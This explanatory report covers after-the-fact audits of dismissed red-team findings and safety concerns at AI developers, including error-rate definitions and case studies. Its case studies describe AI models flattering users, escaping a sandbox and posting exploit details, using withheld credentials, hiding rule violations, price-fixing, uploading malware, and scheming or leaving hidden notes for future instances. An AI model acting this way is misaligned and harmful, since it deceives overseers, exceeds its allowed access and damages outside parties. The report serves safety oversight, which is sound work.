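# Auditing dismissed red-team findings and rejected safety concerns after the fact

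## What a wrongly dismissed concern is and how the error rate is defined

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and outside testers look for ways the model could cause harm and report what they find. Someone decides which reports deserve action, and the rest are dismissed. In an audit of dismissed concerns, reviewers later return to those reports and estimate how many of the dismissals were mistakes. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine and software security, where people have struggled with this kind of estimate for longer than AI developers have.

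OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's pre-release checks: automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, small trials with real users, and red teaming. NIST, the US standards institute, defines red teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, testers in a typical exercise learn what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, to make it do that. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but CSET points out that failing to find one does not prove that there is none.

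The word *concern* covers any reported sign that a model or its test setup may be unsafe, from a formal red-team finding to a monitoring alert or a staff email. *Triage* is the step at which someone decides whether to act on a concern. Setting some concerns aside is healthy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organizations track every issue that red teamers raise and rank it by risk, but it does not call for fixing all of them. A *dismissed concern* is one that was rejected at triage, rated tolerable, postponed without a date or never answered.

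Some dismissals involve hardly any judgment of the concern itself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they differ in what they let people report. Google's program, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, but most of the forms collect only the model's name. A valid warning can therefore be dismissed because it was sent to the wrong place or lacked a version number.

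Developers usually report this work to the public in a *system card*, a document published with a model that describes its safety tests and their results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, sets out the pre-deployment evaluations area by area. Cards tend to cover red teaming only briefly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes many red-teaming campaigns for being run in private and producing only terse summaries, with little detail on method. An outsider who reads such a summary is unlikely to learn what triage removed.

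### Three ways to miss a problem

When a released model turns out to have a problem, people say the developer "missed it". That can mean three quite different things.

Testing may miss a problem because nobody looked for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The automated test results generally looked good because none of the company's pre-launch evaluations tracked that behavior.

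Perhaps the evidence sat in the test data and nobody read it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic went back through 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what turned up: three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest of them in April. The review found all three within about a day of starting. The records had been available for months, and the company concedes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. (Even the review had a gap. Anthropic later found a set of transcripts that its first scan had skipped, and with them a fourth incident, from January.)

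Someone may also have noticed the problem, raised it, and been overruled. Some expert testers of the GPT-4o update reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. That release involved both an untested behavior and a dismissed concern, which is one reason people confuse the two.

This section is mainly about dismissed concerns, but it also covers unread records, because an auditor who searches old files for overruled warnings will also find evidence that never prompted a warning. A dismissed concern is one that a person or monitoring system flagged but that was overruled or left unanswered, such as an automated alert that nobody opened. An unread record is evidence of a problem that no person or system flagged, such as a damning transcript that set off no alert. Only new tests, not this kind of audit, will find problems that nobody looked for and that left no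 trace in the test data.

Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, points out that when an AI tool scans software for security holes and finds none, the result can mean that the code is clean, that the model examined the vulnerable code and judged it safe, or that the vulnerability never reached the model or was lost at a later step. The report usually looks the same in every case. Readers of a system card that lists no serious problems have much the same difficulty telling why none are listed.

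### The table of triage decisions

In a hypothetical example, testers and staff at a developer raise 1,000 concerns about a new model, each about a different possible problem. Triage escalates 100 of them for investigation, and 60 of those turn out to be real. It dismisses the other 900, of which 18 are also real, though nobody at the company could know that.

| | Real problem | No real problem | Total |
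|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Dismissed | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The 18 dismissed concerns that pointed to a real problem are the *false negatives*. There are two natural denominators for calculating an error rate from them, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of more than ten.

The *miss rate* is the share of the real problems raised that triage dismissed:

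$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{18}{60 + 18} = \frac{18}{78} \approx 23\%$$

The *false omission rate* is the share of the dismissed concerns that were real problems:

$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{18}{18 + 882} = \frac{18}{900} = 2\%$$

After rechecking its dismissals, the developer could truthfully announce that 98% of them were correct, even though it had dismissed nearly one in four of the real problems its own people reported. Most readers would take the 2% error rate to be the share of real problems that were dismissed, when it is actually the share of dismissals that were wrong.

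The false omission rate can be low even when the miss rate is high. If the developer had dismissed all 1,000 concerns without reading them, its miss rate would be 100%, but its false omission rate would be only 7.8% (78 in 1,000), and it could still say that 92% of its dismissals were correct. The false omission rate also falls when testers file more trivial complaints. If they filed another 900, all rightly dismissed, and triage were otherwise unchanged, the number of dismissals would double and the false omission rate would halve to 1%. The same 18 real problems would still be wrongly dismissed, so the miss rate would remain 23%.

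The false omission rate can't replace the miss rate, but it is the right number for estimating how much work an audit will take. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer who picks dismissed concerns at random will read about 50 for each real problem found.

*TIBlender* (2026) reports a false omission rate as a false negative rate. The paper describes a system that groups social media posts about cyberattacks into clusters, discards the unimportant ones and writes reports on the rest. In a 31-day trial, it discarded 172,683 clusters as low in severity and eventually issued 8,288 reports. Two security engineers then checked 1,000 of the low-severity discards and found 6 genuine threats, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 0.6%. But that figure is the share of discards that were real threats, which is the false omission rate. Applied to all the low-severity discards, it implies about 1,040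 discarded threats. About 2% of the issued reports were false alarms, so roughly 8,120 were real, which implies a miss rate of about 11% at that stage (1,040 out of 9,160). This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six threats, and the paper's margin of error would allow a miss rate from about 2% to 19%.

Both rates depend on what counts as a "real" concern, which auditors need to define before they count anything. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a *flaw*, a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, from an *incident*, an event in the world that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. An auditor who counts only incidents will find few false negatives, since many flaws never cause harm. Counting every flaw will produce more, including some that the developer knew about and sensibly decided to accept. If two testers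 report the same flaw and triage escalates one report and dismisses the other, the dismissed report should not count as a miss, because the flaw was still escalated.

The miss rate's denominator also contains only problems that somebody raised. Suppose the invented model had another 22 real problems that no tester noticed. The developer would then have caught 60 of 100 real problems, but the miss rate of its triage would still be 23%. A company whose staff have learned to keep quiet could therefore have a very low miss rate.

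### Why the miss rate is normally unknown

A real developer could not fill in every cell of the invented table. It investigates the concerns it escalates, so it learns the 60 and the 40. Dismissing a concern means not investigating it, so the developer knows only the total for the dismissed row, 900.

The developer can therefore easily compute *precision*, the share of escalated concerns that turn out to be real, from its own files. Here it is 60 out of 100. The miss rate is nearly impossible to compute because it depends on the 18. Evron finds the same imbalance in published evaluations of AI code scanners. The evaluations measure precision, cost and whether an attacker could exploit the findings, but they don't count the vulnerabilities that the scanner's own processing steps discard.

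Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can check whether the defendants who were refused bail would have returned. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the decision system that people want to improve.

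Doctors call a version of it *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Anyone who counts only the biopsied patients will conclude that the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a miss rate of 9%.

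But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size turns the 50 confirmed cases into about 67 and the 5 missed cases into 50. By this estimate, the scan misses 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%.

The same thing would happen to the invented developer. Suppose that within a year of release, 2 of its 18 wrongly dismissed concerns cause visible trouble and the other 16 do not. A review of known cases would count 60 problems caught and 2 missed, for a miss rate of about 3%, when the true rate is 18 of 78, or about 23%. Such a review understates the miss rate whenever real problems are less likely to come to light after a dismissal than after an escalation, which is almost always the case.

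Searching dismissed concerns for ones that resemble the real escalated concerns may miss those that were wrongly dismissed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) report a similar problem with medical data in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models on heart tracings from patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test, to predict which of them would need a blocked artery treated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing, at predicting serious heart trouble within 30 days.

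The outcomes in the two groups were not the same, so the comparison isn't clean, but the mechanism Schubert and colleagues propose is quite general. Doctors act on things the tracing does not show, such as symptoms, and a patient who gets the test despite a reassuring tracing probably had some other alarming sign. Among tested patients, a reassuring tracing can therefore be associated with disease. Similarly, in triage, a vague report may get escalated because the person deciding knows and trusts the tester, and a model trained on escalated reports could learn to treat vagueness as a sign of a real problem.

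A developer also can't count on discovering its mistakes in the ordinary course of work. The best figures on this come from security monitoring, where analysts reduce false alarms by adding exclusions that stop a detection rule from firing in certain circumstances. Each exclusion dismisses in advance every future alert of that kind. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added.

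That does not show that the exclusions were wrong, and many of them probably deserved to last. But an attacker with no special privileges could abuse 64.1% of those that named a file or folder, escaping the alarm by choosing the right filename. Maintainers were also no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only defense against a given technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is that someone has the job of adding an exclusion when the noise becomes unbearable, but no one is assigned to remove it later. Dismissed safety concerns are in the same position unless a developer gives someone the job of reopening them. Without that, the 18 stay hidden among the 900 until one causes harm or someone checks a sample.

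## How concerns are dismissed before a release

Companies organize triage differently, but before a concern can change a release, someone usually has to receive it, reproduce it, rate its severity, compare it with other evidence and weigh it in the release decision. Reviewers can set it aside during this process for several common reasons, any of which can be valid: it is out of scope, nobody can reproduce it, it is minor, a safeguard covers it, the metrics contradict it, or there is no time to deal with it.

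The losses can add up even if nobody is careless. If each of the five steps passes on 90% of the real problems that reach it, only about 59% get through all five ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and the other 41% are missed.

### From the first report to the release decision

A concern enters triage when it reaches someone whose job is to deal with it, but many stay in a chat thread or an inbox. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began getting emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, Altman passed the emails on to several deputies to investigate. But the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching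 conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it wasn't obvious who should handle these warnings.

A company can also rule a topic out of scope before anyone reports a problem, as Google does with one category of prompt attack. In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded manipulation and deception in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle such risks through the terms of service, and pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. That is a fair argument about where to focus testing, but the downgrade also means that a tester who notices manipulative behavior has a weaker case for getting it investigated, however good the evidence.

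Next, someone tries to reproduce the problem. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a few failed attempts prove little. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished a task in 2% of conversations. An engineer who tries ten times has an 82% chance of missing it ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$), and would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The model may also have changed since the report. OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April 2025 update alone, so "not reproducible" can mean that the engineer tested a different version.

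Developers can also set aside worse safety test scores as noise. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main new models, did worse than GPT-4o on several kinds of forbidden content. It attributed the declines in three categories, including sexual content involving minors, to "natural noise" because they were not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set aside a decline on hateful images and text for the same reason.

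A result that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Suppose an old model gives 10 unsafe answers to 200 prompts and a new one gives 16. The number of unsafe answers has risen by 60%, but under a standard significance test, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 22% if the models were equally safe. With 2,000 prompts and the same rates, that chance would be well under 1%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many prompts the developer used. If the test was small, the developer doesn't know whether the model got worse.

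Once a concern has been reproduced, it gets a severity rating. The GPT-5 card also disclosed a statistically significant decline in performance on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and concluded that they broke the company's policy but were low in severity. Reading the outputs was right, but the rating depends on who reads them. Majumdar and colleagues note that most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. People with the same gaps could easily underrate a harm that a clinician or a lawyer would recognize.

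The rating also depends on whether the reviewer considers one conversation or all of them. A reviewer who looks at one overly flattering reply will probably call it trivial, which is correct for that reply alone. Across all users, though, a small percentage can be many people. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at the equivalent of 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

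OpenAI promised to follow up on the declines reported in the GPT-5 system card, particularly those on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, but gave no date. These count as dismissed concerns under the definition used here, even though the company disclosed them. Such a promise can also be a sign of a shortage of time, since people are more likely to write that they will follow up than that they ran out of time.

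Reviewers then compare the concern with whatever else they know, which sometimes resolves it. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained that a score of 0.868 on hateful content came from requests to translate forbidden material, and that its policies allow such translation. This is a good dismissal because it gives a specific reason that others could check. An auditor might still ask whether anyone examined the good scores as closely.

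Reviewers may also decide that a safeguard already covers the problem. In 2020, OpenAI's staff were arguing over Replika, an app that ran on the company's technology and let users create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues thought Replika's use of the technology was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

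The ban addressed erotic chat, but Krueger's finding was about people in distress. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Companies can also remove safeguards. By November 2025, OpenAI was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adult ChatGPT users. A company that closes a concern because of a safeguard should reopen it when it removes the safeguard, which requires a written record of the connection.

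The remaining concerns go to the people who decide on the release. They must weigh these concerns against the model's benefits and the downsides of delay, often from a summary. Vague concerns are at a disadvantage because the arguments for launching usually include numbers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account on May 2, 2025, a week after the update's launch.

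The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the new model through its usual reviews. It ran *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users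 and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users, and that one known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

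OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI acknowledges that it should have given the testers' impressions more weight. It also misjudged how strongly its quantitative results counted against their concerns. A good result is evidence against a concern only if the result would probably have been worse had the concern been correct. The offline evaluations included no test for sycophancy, so their results would have been much the same whether or not the model was sycophantic. The A/B test was arguably misleading, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

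Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that after the vibe check, a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model flatters people too much. Suppose also that a model like that would do well in an A/B test 80% of the time, and an ordinary candidate 60% of the time. When the good result comes in, the reviewer's estimate should become

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 36\%$$

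On these assumptions, the good A/B result should have made the reviewer slightly more worried, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to overrule the testers. The company had also just added thumbs-up ratings to the training, so the A/B test partly measured the same kind of approval it had trained the model to get.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because the version it restored, from late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was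 one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own excessive focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. An outsider who read only that statement could easily have misclassified this as a case where nobody noticed the problem before launch.

Accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, because a Slack conversation is not a test finding, and OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*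 points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. But apparently no formal finding connected that rule to the staff's concerns, so an auditor who searched only the formal findings for "sycophancy" would have found nothing.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when metrics such as A/B tests looked good.

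OpenAI soon filled the gap in its sycophancy testing. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 includes a sycophancy evaluation on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had trained the new models against a sycophancy score, so a better result on a similar test is not very surprising. Its check on real traffic is more convincing. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The company was still working on its measurements of emotional dependency. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

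Better evidence that a bad result would stop a launch came in September 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI described new alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely inside the company. Later that month, it canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It had, however, become less prone to laziness. OpenAI's deception tests had mainly tracked progress in early 2025, but by late 2026 deception had contributed to the cancellation of a flagship release. The company therefore seems to have kept its promise to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

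The promise about qualitative signals is harder to check, since none of these later documents describes OpenAI holding back a model because testers disliked it when its test results were good. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, but the model also fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The GPT-4o case was difficult because the test results didn't support the testers' concerns.

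A company might quietly retrain a model after informal testing goes badly and see no reason to announce it, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that this never happened. If OpenAI kept a record of testers' objections, an internal auditor could find out by listing every launch since May 2025 where testers objected but the metrics looked good, and checking what the company decided.

### What a concern log should record

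Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "performative" without a process for turning findings into verified fixes. A log for later audits also has to preserve the concerns that nobody fixed, with enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to work out why.

The table below lists the fields such a log needs, with a possible entry for the GPT-4o update. The severity rating, confidence figure and conditions for reopening are invented, and the rest of the entry draws on OpenAI's account and on Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

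| Field | What to record | Possible entry for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised it, and when | Name or team, and date | Model Behavior team, before the April 2025 launch |
| Model version | The exact version tested | HH |
| Evidence | What the person saw, in their own words, with transcripts | Feels off; too eager to keep talking; over-the-top validation |
| Severity | A rating, for one conversation and for all users | Low for one reply; unknown across 500 million weekly users |
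| Decision | Fix, block, reject, tolerate or postpone | Launch without changes |
| Decider | The person who could have chosen otherwise | Not public |
| Reason | The ground for the decision and the evidence behind it | Good offline evaluations; users in the A/B test liked it |
| Confidence | The decider's estimate that the dismissal is right | 80% |
| What would reopen it | An event, a test result or a date | Complaints about flattery; a working sycophancy test |

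The log has to accept entries as vague as this one. If the form requires a harm category and a reproducible prompt, testers will keep their hunches on Slack, where the auditor may never look. Recording who noticed what, when and in which version should take a minute. The decider can fill in the remaining fields at triage, including for concerns that came in by email or from an automated alert.

The evidence field should keep the observation separate from any theory about it. In 2024, outside red teamers testing a new, more humanlike voice mode for ChatGPT told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI then worked with MIT researchers on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Voice mode made no difference, but the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. If a log had recorded only that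 "voice mode makes people attached", a reviewer could have closed the entry as disproved, even though the testers' actual words would still have been worth a second look. Similarly, a note about GPT-4o's "tone" might have hidden a complaint about flattery.

Recording the version also prevents reviewers from closing a concern too early. After OpenAI withdrew HH, someone could reasonably have marked any concern about HH as resolved, even though GG had a similar problem and hundreds of millions of people were using it again. Before closing a concern because the model is gone, a reviewer should check whether the model's predecessor and successor behave the same way.

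People who dismiss concerns may resist putting a number on their confidence, but the number lets an auditor check their judgment across many cases. If someone dismisses 200 concerns and is 95% sure each time, about 10 of those dismissals should turn out to be wrong. If 40 are wrong, that person is badly overconfident, and the auditor should look first at the other concerns they dismissed. They have to record the number when they make the decision, because people rarely remember having been 95% sure of something that turned out to be false.

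The last field, the reopening condition, matters most for concerns that a company dismisses for lack of evidence or time. At the time of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI had a sycophancy evaluation in development. A reopening condition in the log would have required someone to run that evaluation on HH as soon as it worked, whether or not users had complained by then. A date works as a fallback because it prompts someone to review the concern even if nothing else happens.

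## Comparing old system cards with later incidents

Anyone can compare a developer's old system cards with later incidents, even without access to its internal concern log. Developers often describe a problem in a card and explain why they released the model anyway, which puts a dismissal on the public record. If that problem later causes harm, the dismissal may have been a mistake. If an incident resembles nothing in the earlier cards, perhaps nobody tested for the problem, or perhaps someone raised it and the developer left it out.

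Outside groups already analyze system cards, but an audit of dismissals also has to check what happened after the cards were published. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, maps the findings in another Anthropic card onto the institute's own risk framework.

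### Coding the cards and matching the incidents

The auditor should start by saving the card as first published, because developers revise cards after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Sixteen days later, the company changed the summary's description of alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low" to match the body. The correction was small, but auditors working from different versions would have recorded different ratings.

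Each concern gets its own row in a spreadsheet. The row records what the model did, in which version and how often, how serious the developer thought it was, what the developer changed, and why the release went ahead. Admitted weaknesses in the tests, such as a situation that an evaluation couldn't imitate, need rows too.

Severity is hard to code because developers often rate the model as a whole instead of each problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating covers the chance that the model's autonomous actions contribute to very serious harm later, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model could break into a company's database without proving the rating wrong. An auditor who recorded "very low" for each reckless act would therefore misreport Anthropic's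 judgment.

A second person should list the incidents without having read the cards, noting when each happened and when it became public. A card can count as an earlier warning only if the developer published it before the incident. The auditor then compares the two lists under a rule fixed in advance. For example, the rule could separate cases where a model did the same thing, cases where it went wrong in the same way but did something different, and cases that share only a broad label.

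Suppose a developer's cards contain 120 tolerated concerns, and 20 incidents follow. The auditor links 6 of the concerns to 9 of the incidents:

$$\text{tolerated concerns that led to harm} = \frac{6}{120} = 5\%$$

$$\text{incidents with an earlier trace} = \frac{9}{20} = 45\%$$

If the matches are sound, the false omission rate among the disclosed concerns is at least 5%, since many real problems never cause a public incident. The other 11 incidents match nothing in the cards, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone inside the company had warned of them. An outsider also can't get a miss rate from either figure, because that requires counting the real problems that the developer quietly fixed.

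### Anthropic's cards and its cybersecurity incidents

After studying the four break-ins by Claude models during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic blamed two faults. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said, as it had in the August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Its two examples were credential searches by Mythos Preview and price-fixing by Fable 5. But it conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

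Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports that earlier versions of the model searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that the company had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source code. It also reports that one version published an internal user's work on a public website against that user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, took down similar evaluations for everyone, despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

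The incident most similar to the later break-ins was a sandbox escape. A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both and gained broad internet access in the process. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The escape was less serious than attacking strangers because the model had been told to attempt it, but the model still broke through a network barrier and acted on the real internet without permission. Anthropic's later choice of examples left this incident out, so an auditor who relied on those examples would have missed the closest match.

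Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It adjusted the training several times and considered the final model greatly improved, though not free of such behavior. It released the model to a small group of partners because it thought the benefits, especially for defending software, justified risks that seemed manageable. It also urged those partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

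The card's most useful warning was about the tests. Anthropic admitted that when it first let staff use the model in February, after a 24-hour alignment review, it hadn't known how risky the early versions were. It had struggled to make its automated audits imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the reckless acts happened. By April it had improved its coverage "somewhat". The four break-ins also happened in long sessions, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, on computers with unintended internet access. Anthropic later said it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real.

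While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks at that model's level of capability, but it warned that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. Two months later it released Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained. When a company accepts errors for a reason like this, an auditor should note that the reason doesn't extend to more capable models and check the next system card for evidence that the company fixed the errors.

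Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had it run a simulated vending machine business against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a system prompt warning that only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year. Only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. It described this as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway under the label "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation, but it refused to commit insurance fraud.

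In the worst of the break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software repository. Its reasoning was very similar to that behind the simulated price-fixing, though the actions have little in common. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

In the card, Anthropic relayed Andon Labs' finding that the model had partially regressed from Opus 4.8, but didn't give the price-fixing its own severity rating. Anthropic also disclosed that the model sometimes probed the limits of its sandbox in ways its task did not strictly require. Anthropic's monitoring had caught the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

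The price-fixing probably can't count as an earlier warning of the four break-ins. All four happened in tests of the kind that Anthropic runs before release, so Mythos 5 had probably already attacked real systems when the card came out. If so, Anthropic published the milder sign while its records of the worse one were still unread.

The number of break-ins that these two cards foreshadowed therefore depends heavily on the matching rule. If the auditor requires an earlier case of a model attacking an outside organization's systems, none of the four match. If any reckless behavior counts, all four match, but the dates rule out at least the one from January, which happened before either card existed. Anthropic says it uses "recklessness" somewhat loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore commonsense or explicit safety constraints, and almost any harm caused by an AI agent would fit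 that description.

An auditor can measure this problem by mixing unrelated cards with the right ones. If coders find a match for 70% of incidents in the unrelated cards, an 80% match rate in the right cards means very little.

Even a sound match between a system card's warning and a later incident would not show that Anthropic was wrong to release Mythos Preview or Fable 5. The break-ins happened in the company's own tests, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so holding back either release would not have prevented them. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The warnings were more relevant to how carefully Anthropic should isolate and monitor its test environments. Because developers use system cards to explain release decisions, an auditor working from them can easily blame the wrong decision.

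### An outside tester's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published in May, appears to contain a flagrant dismissal. It includes the conclusions of Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic hired to test an early version of the model. Apollo advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally" because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. In the tests, the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

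Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had tested. That version obeyed harmful instructions in system prompts far too readily, and most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told it to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic found that it had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it didn't think the omission explained everything, changed the training in several other ways. One of its own evaluations included prompts that asked the model to help sell sham medical products. Early versions complied in almost every case, while the final version complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

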